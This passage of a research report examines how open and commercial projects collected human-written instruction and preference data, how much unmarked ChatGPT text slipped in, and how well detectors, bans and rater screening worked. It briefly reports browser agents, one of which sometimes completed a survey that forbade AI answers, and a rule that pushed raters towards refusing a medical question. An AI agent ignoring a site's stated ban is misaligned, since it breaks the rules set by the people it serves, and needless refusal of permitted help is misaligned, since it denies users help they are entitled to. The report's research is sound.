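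Without contributor IDs, outsiders can't test Conover's view that heavy contributors were less of a problem than they would have been on the open internet. They also can't check whether the 20 prizewinners made more mistakes than other contributors. The three questions about musical instruments could have come from one employee using a template or from three who saw the same example.

The lack of IDs also makes any error rate less certain. Suppose an auditor checks 400 random records and, without knowing it, has picked ten each from 40 employees. People tend to repeat their own mistakes, so ten records from one person contain less information than ten from different people. If $m$ is the number of records per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors by the same person, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

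$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With $m=10$ and $\rho=0.2$, the factor is 2.8. The 400 records then give only as much precision as about 143 independent ones, and a margin of error of five percentage points becomes about eight. An auditor can calculate this correction or take one message per person with OpenAssistant's data, but can do neither with Dolly's.

The Dolly data has no review labels, which rules out other comparisons. OpenAssistant's data shows that all six people who judged the misplaced Jeff Bezos reply thought it was bad. For Dolly's king of Holland answer, we can't tell whether a colleague read it and missed the mistake or nobody read it. The records also don't show which answers employees wrote to colleagues' questions. That option was the nearest thing to peer review in the process, but nobody can check whether it improved the answers.

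## How much of the "human-written" text came from AI?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much unmarked AI-written text got into the OpenAssistant or Dolly data. Both projects banned such text, but ChatGPT was available throughout and was good at answering requests.

### Why the ban mattered

One reason for the ban was that both projects wanted to avoid OpenAI's restriction on training competing models. Another was that if a volunteer pasted in ChatGPT's refusal of a risky request, the model would learn OpenAI's policy instead of OpenAssistant's, which favored warnings over refusals. The ban also supported the claim that people had written the data, which matters to anyone studying how people ask and answer questions.

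The acceptable amount of AI text depends on which of these reasons matters to the data's user. A hundred ChatGPT answers among tens of thousands would barely change what a model learns and so would do little damage to a project's policy. But a company that chose the data to avoid conflict with OpenAI's terms might worry about even one such answer.

OpenAssistant applied its ban on AI-written text to its dataset but not to every model it trained. Kilcher and colleagues published the settings for one model, which list 88,407 training examples from six sources. About 30% come from Vicuna, whose responses were written by a language model, and Code Alpaca, a machine-generated set of programming tasks.

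### Searching for telltale phrases

OpenAssistant used several automatic tests to find ChatGPT's text. Besides "as a large language model", Kilcher and colleagues searched for phrases such as "knowledge cutoff after September 2021", which a volunteer had little reason to write. Because the first phrase resembles the required disclaimer, a search for it could make mistakes in both directions:

| Message | What an exact search for "as a large language model" does |
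|---|---|
| A ChatGPT refusal that contains the phrase | Removes it |
| The same refusal after a volunteer deletes the phrase | Misses it |
| A pancake recipe from ChatGPT | Misses it, because the recipe has no reason to contain the phrase |
| A volunteer's own medical answer, ending "as a large language model, I can make mistakes" | Removes it |

ChatGPT tended to describe itself when refusing a request or saying it had no opinion. The search was therefore probably best at finding answers that reflected OpenAI's policy, and much worse at finding ChatGPT's ordinary recipes, essays and explanations.

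Edited copies of AI text are harder to deal with because, as worded, LAION's guidelines banned only pasting "without editing". They also banned grammatical errors, which gave people writing in a second language a good reason to have ChatGPT polish their own drafts. Databricks was stricter and banned any use of generative AI in writing the text.

### Bans and down-votes

When OpenAssistant banned someone for posting ChatGPT's answers, it also deleted all of that person's contributions, including any they had written themselves. This is harsh, but it makes sense if moderators assume that a person they catch once has probably done it before. Kilcher and colleagues don't say how many people the project banned or how many messages it deleted.

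The project also encouraged volunteers to vote on one another's replies, which Kilcher and colleagues say helped to filter out generic and possibly AI-generated text. Voting does this only if the AI text is worse than the alternatives. The guidelines asked for polite, well-organised replies without typos, which ChatGPT could produce in seconds, so a volunteer who pasted in a good ChatGPT answer might well have earned points for it.

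Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cannot remove all of ChatGPT's text and that users of the data may need to filter it further. They also think some contributors may have automated their data entry.

Databricks doesn't describe any check for AI text. An employee who wanted one of the contest's 20 prizes had a reason to use ChatGPT, although colleagues might have noticed. A check would have been useless for many Dolly records, because an answer like "Vermeer" is the same whether a person or an AI writes it.

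### The messages marked as synthetic

OpenAssistant's first release contains 8,576 messages that the project marked as synthetic, 5.3% of the total, which are separate from the banned text. Each record has a field that shows whether a model wrote the message and another for the model's name. In OpenAssistant's published sample record, an early version of the project's own assistant wrote the story set in 2035.

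Developers can easily exclude these messages, and the main training file apparently contains none of them. But the field can't identify a reply that a volunteer copied from ChatGPT, because the software would have recorded it as the volunteer's own.

The sample record also shows that AI text doesn't reliably rank low. The story received a mediocre quality score but ranks first among the replies to its prompt.

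### What paid workers were doing in 2023

The closest evidence comes from studies of crowd workers, who are paid to do small tasks online. Around 1 June 2023, about seven weeks after OpenAssistant's first release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts, and received 46 different summaries from 44 workers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

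Researchers trained a classifier to detect AI-written summaries, using summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and new ones from ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Keystroke records gave some support to these results. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. The sample is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from 20% to 45%.

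GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, did much worse, identifying only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. Their own classifier worked well because its training data included human answers to the same task written before ChatGPT came out. OpenAssistant has no such answers, since the project began after ChatGPT's release.

These rates may be too high or too low for the two open datasets. They may be too high because volunteers, unlike paid workers, didn't earn more by working faster, and many wanted to build an alternative to ChatGPT, so they had little reason to fill it with ChatGPT's text. They may be too low because a volunteer answering a prompt could paste it straight into ChatGPT, which made cheating even easier than in the summary task. Contributors probably also used AI more for answers than for questions, since a long answer takes far more effort to write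 than a one-line question.

### Does telling people not to use AI work?

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested deterrents in a larger experiment, described in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They gave a similar task to 720 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and combined three kinds of request with three levels of difficulty. The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group.

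| Request to workers | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect: use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct: don't use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request alone, which is closest to what OpenAssistant and Databricks did, lowered the estimate by less than four percentage points. Adding an obstacle brought it down to about 16% of summaries. Of the 31 workers whom the researchers had caught through strong evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

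The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that down-votes removed AI text. Summaries the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords in the abstracts, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled as human. The AI-labelled summaries were also much more similar to one another. A reviewer who reads one reply at a time would notice the better coverage but not the similarity.

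### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

Online workers still use AI, but how much they use it varies widely between platforms. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those from after 2022 than in earlier ones. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They recorded copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI.

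On the basic version of the survey, these methods flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure probably reflects that platform more than people in general. About 41% of its participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

Xu and Malkin also tested two deterrents:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** On Prolific, the share they flagged fell from four people in 50 to none in 50. The difference is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.
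- **Disabling copying and pasting.** On Mechanical Turk, they estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Another problem took its place, as 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy.

The Mechanical Turk result suggests that blocking AI doesn't make careless workers careful. If OpenAssistant had disabled pasting, it would also have made contributing harder for honest volunteers, who had good reasons to paste in code or a draft from a text editor.

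Many researchers still rely on signs of AI use that would be little help with OpenAssistant's data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 people, while 14 mentioned formatting marks. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to write as a chatbot and to use such marks for lists, tables and code.

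Speed may not be a good sign of AI use either. The suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The strongest sign in the study was a pattern of copying the survey's text and pasting in something from elsewhere. Neither OpenAssistant nor Databricks published any record of pasting, so nobody can apply this test to their data.

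A similar project today would also have to deal with browser agents, AI systems that operate websites for a user. Xu and Malkin tested three of them on a survey in February 2026. When the survey asked for answers without AI, the agents from Anthropic and Google never completed it in 30 attempts each, and Perplexity's completed it seven times. A written ban may therefore stop some agents even when their users would have ignored it. But agents have developed quickly since then, and a determined user could write more careful instructions than the researchers did.

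### Why a detector would not settle the question

Suppose 5% of 10,000 messages are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the human messages. It correctly flags 400 of the 500 AI-written messages and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 human ones. The share of flagged messages that are really AI-written is

$$\frac{400}{400+475}\approx 46\%.$$

More than half of the accusations would be false, even though the detector seems fairly accurate, so it would be a poor basis for banning volunteers and deleting everything they had written. It might be good enough for cleaning a training set, since deleting all 875 flagged messages would reduce the AI-written share from 5% to 1.1% and lose only 5% of the human text.

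The detector could also help to estimate the total. If $f$ is the share of messages it flags, $c$ the share of AI text it catches and $a$ its false alarm rate, the share of AI text is

$$\frac{f-a}{c-a}.$$

In the example this gives $(0.0875-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)=0.05$, which is correct. Veselovsky and colleagues used this kind of correction for one of their estimates. But the answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the detector flags 8% of human messages, because these people were trying to sound like a chatbot, the same 875 flags imply that only about 1% of the messages are AI-written.

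An auditor would therefore need replies that people had certainly written themselves under OpenAssistant's guidelines, perhaps while recording their screens, and answers to the same prompts from the ChatGPT of early 2023. The 8,576 marked messages are a poor substitute if most of them, like the sample story, came from OpenAssistant's own models, because their text might be easier or harder to detect than ChatGPT's.

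## How did other open projects write and check their guidelines?

OpenAssistant relied mainly on three strangers voting on each message, and Databricks apparently relied on its employees' good sense. Other open projects put more effort into revising contributions or training and testing contributors. Several also published figures that help readers judge whether the extra effort was worthwhile.

### Sending work back for revision

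*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 1,616 language tasks, such as classifying or rewriting text. Each task has a written definition, right and wrong sample answers with explanations, and, on average, about 3,100 items to solve. The 88 contributors were students, some working on a class project, and language-processing practitioners who answered a public call.

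Contributors submitted their tasks on GitHub, where a program first checked them for missing fields, duplicate items and badly unbalanced answers. One or two expert contributors then read each task's definition and asked for changes until they thought an average speaker could do the task by following it. This usually took four to six rounds over several days. Crowdworkers then commented on the English definitions, and one of the paper's authors used their comments to improve the definitions.

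OpenAssistant's reviewers labelled messages but apparently didn't return them to the writers. Someone who forgot a medical disclaimer got a low score at most, whereas a reviewer on GitHub could have asked for the missing sentence. Revision takes a lot of work, but it was practical for Wang and colleagues because each definition covers thousands of items. Five rounds of review for each message in OpenAssistant's first release would have meant more than 800,000 rounds.

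The project also encouraged contributors who drew a task from an existing dataset to reuse the original crowdworkers' instructions in the task's definition. Tk-Instruct, the model trained on the collection, receives the definition along with each item. It beat InstructGPT, a model 16 times its size, by 9.9 points on 119 English tasks it hadn't trained on, as measured by how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The definitions were evidently clear enough to be useful, but the two models differ in too many ways for this result to show how much the review rounds helped.

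### Letting volunteers edit one another

The project most like OpenAssistant is Aya, organised by the research community of the AI company Cohere. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and that the project produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and responses in 65 languages. Only about 2% of the pairs are in English, and the most common language is Malagasy.

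Volunteers could write a new pair, edit an existing one or rate an edit. Editing also helped train volunteers. The project loaded about a million machine-translated examples onto its website, partly so newcomers could see what instruction data looks like. The paper's appendix includes the contributor guidelines.

Some contributors still didn't follow the examples and guidelines. One person with 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic used a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the response, without any request. Singh and colleagues concluded that they needed a more systematic way to check quality.

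Halfway through, the project introduced the Aya Score, which reflected how other volunteers rated a person's work and appeared on the public leaderboard. Contributions then increased and responses became longer. The accompanying guidance was to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, so the longer responses suggest that volunteers followed it. They are weak evidence that the answers improved, because the correlation between a pair's length and its approval rate was 0.27, so length accounts for only about 7% of the variation in approval.

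Volunteers gave a thumbs-up to about 81% of the original Aya pairs they rated, compared with 50% for xP3, an older multilingual collection built from templates. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own community's work, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which rule a pair broke.

The ratings also didn't decide what went into the dataset. Singh and colleagues released every original pair, and added an edited version when it differed by at least five characters. Correcting "monospony", the misspelling that passed OpenAssistant's review, changes only two characters, so under Aya's rule the dataset would have kept the mistake and left out the correction. Larger corrections appear alongside the originals, so a developer who trains on the whole dataset trains on both.

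This leniency helped smaller languages. OpenAssistant's finished trees contain hardly any Korean or Swedish, whereas Aya included any language with at least 50 contributions, such as Kurdish, which had 79. But some languages had very few people to review contributions. In 12 of them, the five most active people contributed everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did all the writing and editing.

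### Paying and testing the raters

The chip company NVIDIA started its HelpSteer datasets after finding limitations in OpenAssistant's data. Its contractors mostly scored model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), the contractors received guidelines that defined every rating level, with worked examples, and took a course that ended in a test on 35 responses.

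The course and test weren't enough to produce better data than OpenAssistant's volunteers did. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from the same base model on different datasets and tested how often each one scored the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | Overall | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
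| OpenAssistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

The first HelpSteer had only one rater per response, and its prompts covered only business uses, which may explain its poor result. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA hired about 1,000 raters through the data company Scale AI, assigned at least three to each response, and used more varied prompts and stronger models. The comparison doesn't show how much each change mattered. It also somewhat overstates HelpSteer2's advantage, because the researchers tuned the weights of its five ratings on this benchmark.

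OpenAssistant's data did as well as HelpSteer2 on ordinary chat and almost as well on reasoning. It did worse when both responses were fairly good and when the right choice was to refuse an unsafe request. OpenAssistant banned prompts that the assistant would have to refuse, which may explain part of the safety gap.

### How much of the agreement came from filtering?

NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

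$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference between raters}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}.$$

HelpSteer2's kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team improved the process, and to 0.791 after a final filter. Its kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.428. The improvements included clarifying how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as unclear prompts. But the team also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings per response. In all, it excluded about half of the ratings.

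Filtering can make raters appear to agree when they don't. HelpSteer2's final filter removed cases in which the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. If two people rated responses at random on a five-point scale, kappa would be zero before filtering. The filter would discard six of the 25 possible pairs of ratings. The average squared difference among the remaining pairs would be 1.68, compared with 3.37 expected by chance, so kappa would rise to 0.5.

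HelpSteer2's raters weren't choosing at random, and clearer guidelines probably helped. But the published figures don't show how much of the rise in agreement came from raters understanding the task better and how much came from discarding ratings that disagreed.

The same caution applies to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which reports a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons between two responses, again after keeping the three closest judgements and dropping large disagreements. More than 6,400 people took part. Raters for scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers.

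### Clearer priorities, fewer hard cases

HelpSteer3's guidelines settle some conflicts that OpenAssistant's left open. They put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length should usually not directly affect a ranking, but raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses. Raters could look up facts with a search engine but couldn't use AI tools, and the companies that supplied the raters took steps to prevent AI use.

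The guidelines also exclude many of the hardest cases. Raters had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and any request for unsafe content, even for a novel. The earlier question about taking paracetamol after ibuprofen would never have been ranked. Skipping such requests probably makes it easier for raters to agree, but the data then can't show how an assistant should word a medical warning.

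Raters had to explain each choice in a sentence or two, which gives some evidence of how they applied the rules. Wang and colleagues searched these explanations for typical words and found that 31.2% mentioned length. This seems high, since length should rarely affect the ranking. Some raters may have been breaking ties or objecting to irrelevant padding, which the guidelines count under clarity. OpenAssistant's rankings have no explanations, so even this rough check is impossible for them.

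The people who manage the raters may matter as much as the text of the guidelines. Scale AI's raters often called one response clearly better, while raters at Translated, the company that handled the multilingual comparisons, more often judged the two responses to be close. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

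### Employing people to write in Polish

*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a government-funded Polish project that put more effort into preparing its writers than OpenAssistant did. It employed more than 50 graduates, most with degrees in linguistics or other humanities, and trained new ones for four weeks. They met weekly, and an experienced colleague with a doctorate reviewed every instruction and gave feedback.

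PLLuM's writers also had to imitate a language model. According to the published summary of their guidelines, the assistant uses masculine forms by default because the Polish word "model" is masculine, but it switches if the user asks, a rule that English wouldn't need. When a user asks whether coffee is better than tea, the assistant explains that this depends on the person. In dialogues, only the assistant's side has to be grammatical and polite, so the user's side can be more realistic than in OpenAssistant, which banned typos. PLLuM also included random text, false premises and passages with no request, to teach the model to handle them.

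Pęzik and colleagues didn't measure agreement because they considered it unsuitable for tasks such as writing emails, where two people can write different but equally good ones. Two reviewers could still have judged the same email against the same rule, and their agreement would have shown whether the rule was clear.

Emails provide the best evidence that the careful writing helped. In Polish, the first line after a greeting such as "Szanowny Panie," ("Dear Sir,") begins with a lowercase letter, and no comma separates the closing phrase from the signature. Early PLLuM models followed these rules inconsistently, and fewer than 100 well-written examples fixed this. By contrast, an email in the style of GPT-4 opened with a literal Polish translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health".

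The corpus didn't supply knowledge of Poland, however. On a 600-question test of Polish language and culture, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 38.7% after training on PLLuM's instructions, below the 47.8% of Meta's own assistant version. It scored 65.2% when it was trained on a large amount of ordinary Polish text before the instructions.

Models helped with some of these instructions, although PLLuM calls them "organic". According to *PLLuM* (2025), annotators created some dialogues with early PLLuM models, then checked and refined the drafts. Writers of programming answers could also consult a model from the French company Mistral if they verified its output. Databricks' rules would have prohibited both practices.

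### What can outsiders check?

Publishing the rules is of limited use if outsiders can't see the work done under them. The projects differ in both respects:

| Project | Published rules | What happened to weak or disputed work |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Criteria for reviewers | Contributors revised it on GitHub |
| Aya | Contributor guidelines | Original pairs stayed in the dataset whatever their ratings |
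| HelpSteer2 | Rating guidelines, with some of the examples | NVIDIA excluded about half of the ratings |
| HelpSteer3 | Rating guidelines | NVIDIA dropped comparisons with large disagreements |
| PLLuM | A summary | A senior colleague gave the writer feedback |

OpenAssistant compares well here, because it put its rejected and deleted messages in a separate file that anyone can study.

PLLuM released only 1,278 of its 47,295 organic instructions. The sample, which Pęzik and colleagues call representative, covers a wide range of tasks but not in their original proportions. Factual questions make up 43% of the full collection but 6% of the sample, while trick or confusing prompts make up 3% of the collection and 10% of the sample. The team also prepared the sample after the main project had ended. An error rate measured on it therefore wouldn't apply to the instructions that trained the models.

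Outsiders can read far more of No Robots, a 2023 dataset of 10,000 requests and responses, but can learn less about how people made it. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* credits "skilled human annotators". The records, like Dolly's, have no field for the writer or for reviewers' ratings. In a copy of the card from Hugging Face, the space for a link to a research paper is blank. The card also lists a non-commercial licence, so the dataset wouldn't have met the need that led Databricks to create Dolly.

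### From writing answers to judging them

By late 2025, people still played a large part in open training data, but often by judging what models had written. Human annotators wrote 5.9% of the responses in HelpSteer2, and 17 models generated all the responses in HelpSteer3. PLLuM relied more on human writing. People wrote 49% of its training examples (the "organic" instructions), 44% were converted from existing language resources, and models generated the remaining 7%.

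Pęzik and colleagues also reviewed 12 families of open models and found that only two, Dolly and OLMo, had published their full instruction data. The developers of several others, including DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi, used models to generate much of their instruction data.

When a model writes the data, the guidelines become part of its prompt. PLLuM's team generated one set of synthetic instructions by giving a Mistral model detailed specifications of content, style and format at each step. This solves OpenAssistant's problem of volunteers who never opened the rules, though a model can still misapply them. The same model also checked the results, so its checks could easily have missed places where it had misapplied the specifications.

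Programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding, but Wang and colleagues argue that people are still needed for work that programs can't check, such as an engaging story. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, despite having the strongest models. The hiring suggests that the companies valued the work, but it doesn't show whether they wanted people to write answers or to judge them.

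PLLuM's experience shows why that difference matters. After the initial training, annotators who knew Polish well mostly chose between responses written by various models, and the team trained its own models on those preferences. Many of the responses came from models trained mainly on English, and some of the English-style punctuation in emails came back.

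## How do commercial pipelines pass on and enforce their rules, and how do the open projects compare?

In a commercial pipeline, paid contractors produce data for an AI company, directly or through a vendor. The company can choose its writers, train them in working hours and stop giving work to people who ignore the rules. OpenAssistant could ban people but accepted anyone who signed up, and Databricks invited its whole workforce. The documented cases show less clearly than one might expect that commercial pipelines get better adherence, and companies rarely release enough information for outsiders to test it.

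### From a policy to a worker's screen

Suppose a company wants its assistant to warn users about the risks when it gives medical advice. The company or its vendor turns this policy into written instructions with examples. The vendor tests candidates, trains those who pass, answers their questions and checks some of their work. It can remove people who keep leaving out the warning.

Vendors such as Surge AI and Remotasks, a division of Scale AI, automate much of the work of passing on and enforcing their rules. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of The Verge's interviews with more than two dozen annotators, mentions qualification exams, training, performance monitoring and deep secrecy about what the work is for. Secrecy can begin with recruitment. A Guardian investigation of the people who train Google's AI, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm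 Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), opens with a recruiter approaching a technical writer in Texas about a job with a vague title.

No set of rules covers every case, so adherence depends partly on whether contributors know what they are building. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were building an open alternative to ChatGPT and could ask themselves what such an assistant should do. A contractor who doesn't know what the product is has less to guide them when the instructions don't cover a case.

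### InstructGPT's contractors

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an unusually full account of a commercial pipeline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates for the training work first took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, such as violent or political material, and OpenAI compared their answers with its researchers' answers.
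- They ranked model responses, and OpenAI again measured agreement with its researchers.
- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. OpenAssistant had no comparable writing test, so a volunteer's first attempt at a delicate reply could go straight into the dataset.

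The contractors then went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to make this close contact possible. The training data includes demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000, an average of roughly 325 demonstrations and 825 ranking tasks per contractor. The average OpenAssistant volunteer wrote about 11 messages, so a contractor could apply a rule many more times than a volunteer could after having it explained once.

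All 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The equivalent figure for OpenAssistant's website was 81%. The contractors' result is encouraging, but about half the team didn't answer, and people can feel sure about instructions without following them.

### Which rules applied to the training data?

OpenAI, like OpenAssistant, revised its instructions during the project. Ouyang and colleagues amended passages that proved confusing or inconsistent. They also dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because contractors had to speculate too much about how someone might use it. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the response contained violence or denigrated a protected group. OpenAssistant's "not appropriate" label would have benefited from a similar revision.

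The biggest change was in priorities. Contractors labelling the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed this order for most tasks in the final evaluation of the models. The paper reprints part of the evaluation instructions but only outlines the training ones, so a reader who assumed that the printed rules produced the training data would wrongly conclude that its labellers usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

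The earlier question about taking paracetamol after ibuprofen shows the difference. Suppose a contractor has to choose between "Yes, they work differently, so go ahead" and "I can't give medical advice." If helpfulness comes first, the contractor should choose "go ahead." Under the evaluation instructions, a much more helpful response can beat a slightly safer one only outside high-stakes areas, which include medical advice. The contractor should therefore probably choose the refusal, even though it would count as dodging the question under OpenAssistant's guidelines.

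A rule can also produce unwanted results when contractors follow it faithfully. OpenAI told its contractors to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why the trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer.

### Did the screening improve agreement?

Contractors who had passed the screening test agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a separate, unscreened group through the same vendors to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model too. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

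So the unscreened group agreed more, by more than the stated margins of error. The figures don't support the idea that screening made people apply the rules more consistently. They don't show that screening was useless either, because the test also selected for good writing and an eye for sensitive content, which agreement on rankings doesn't measure. The two groups may also have compared different responses.

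An agreement rate of 73% may sound worse than it is. If two people each choose the response the rules favour with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Setting this to 0.726 gives a $q$ of about 0.84, so each person could be right 84% of the time. The calculation assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that people don't share misunderstandings.

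OpenAI also had little protection against one person's mistakes. To save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons, whereas OpenAssistant collected three rankings. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and ranking nine produces 36 comparisons, so someone who misread a rule could add many wrong comparisons to the data at once.

### Anthropic's lighter touch

Anthropic deliberately gave its crowdworkers less direction, largely letting them use their own intuitions about what counts as helpful or harmful (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful response. The researchers hoped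 that a large, varied dataset would be about as valuable as a smaller one they had checked more carefully.

Workers still saw basic instructions in a pop-up window when they first loaded the task, and they could consult them throughout. The helpfulness task linked to a longer page with worked examples. About 30 selected workers also received guidance on Slack, where the researchers discussed difficult cases with them. In these respects, Anthropic's rules were easier to find than OpenAssistant's.

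The longer page warned workers that the assistant had no internet access and often made up websites, so they should be very suspicious of any link. It also asked them to check specific claims and never to reward a falsehood. Yet Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, even though clicking a link is one of the easiest checks. The researchers say they hadn't expected much fact-checking, although the page asked for it.

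The spot checks were unlikely to catch someone who wrote interesting prompts but rewarded a fake link every time, because researchers looked at how well people wrote and how varied their conversations were. They expected good writers to be good judges of responses too. They focused on the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and banned a small number of people for very poor work.

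Bai and colleagues later compared workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers and found agreement of about 63%. On the same assumptions as before, and if workers and researchers were equally reliable, each would be right about 76% of the time. OpenAI's closer supervision may not explain the difference, because the two projects used different conversations and OpenAI's figure measures agreement among contractors rather than between workers and researchers.

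Anthropic also tried peer review, in which workers rated one another's conversations and choices, but the results were discouraging. Workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to judge, and reviewing skill was a poor predictor of writing skill. OpenAssistant relied on peer review much more heavily, and its point system may have penalised ambitious contributors in the same way.

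The method of payment probably affected the data as well. Anthropic set its rates well above California's minimum wage, and it paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk per task but could pay those on Upwork by the hour. Bai and colleagues found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations, but the Mechanical Turk workers were faster and produced about 80% of the data.

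### Auditing the data that Anthropic released

Anthropic published many of these comparisons, so outsiders could look for mistakes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used an algorithm based on the assumption that texts with similar content should have the same label. If a conversation is marked harmless but very similar ones are marked harmful, the algorithm flags it as a probable error.

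The algorithm used by Zhu and colleagues flagged 15.11% of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data, the highest rate among the 11 datasets in the study. Much of this came from how the researchers had prepared the data. They split each pair into two separate conversations and marked the less harmful one as harmless. If both responses explain how to drug someone's drink, the slightly less harmful one is labeled "harmless", even though no worker gave it that label. When the researchers kept the pairs together, the algorithm flagged 5.4%.

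Zhu and colleagues also analysed another Anthropic dataset, in which people had attacked a model and each conversation had a harmfulness score. They again split up the conversations, this time giving each exchange the label of the whole conversation. The algorithm flagged 12.36% of these labels. In one flagged exchange, a user wants help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The exchange was labelled "harmful", probably because of something later in the conversation.

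Even the 5.4% is an estimate of suspicious labels, since people didn't check all of them. Correcting the flagged pairs raised the accuracy of a model trained on them from 63.7% to 70.3%, but the algorithm had corrected the test labels too. On test pairs where the original and corrected labels agreed, accuracy rose only from 70.2% to 72.2%.

Workers were allowed to use their own judgement, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations can be subjective, so the 5.4% is also not the share of workers' choices that broke Anthropic's rules. Buyl and colleagues' 28.9% for the same data concerned a separate list of principles, so the two figures are not comparable.

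### Sending questions back automatically

OpenAI later used software to enforce some of its rules while people were still writing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. SimpleQA is for testing models rather than training them, but the method could also apply to writing demonstrations.

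Each question had to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, because both "Chicago" and the name of their law firm are correct. The writer would have to ask which city or which company. OpenAI used ChatGPT as a classifier to detect violations such as several possible answers or missing units, and sent those questions back to their writers for revision.

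A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. When the researchers read these, they found three kinds of cause:

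| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The automatic grader had made a mistake | 15 |
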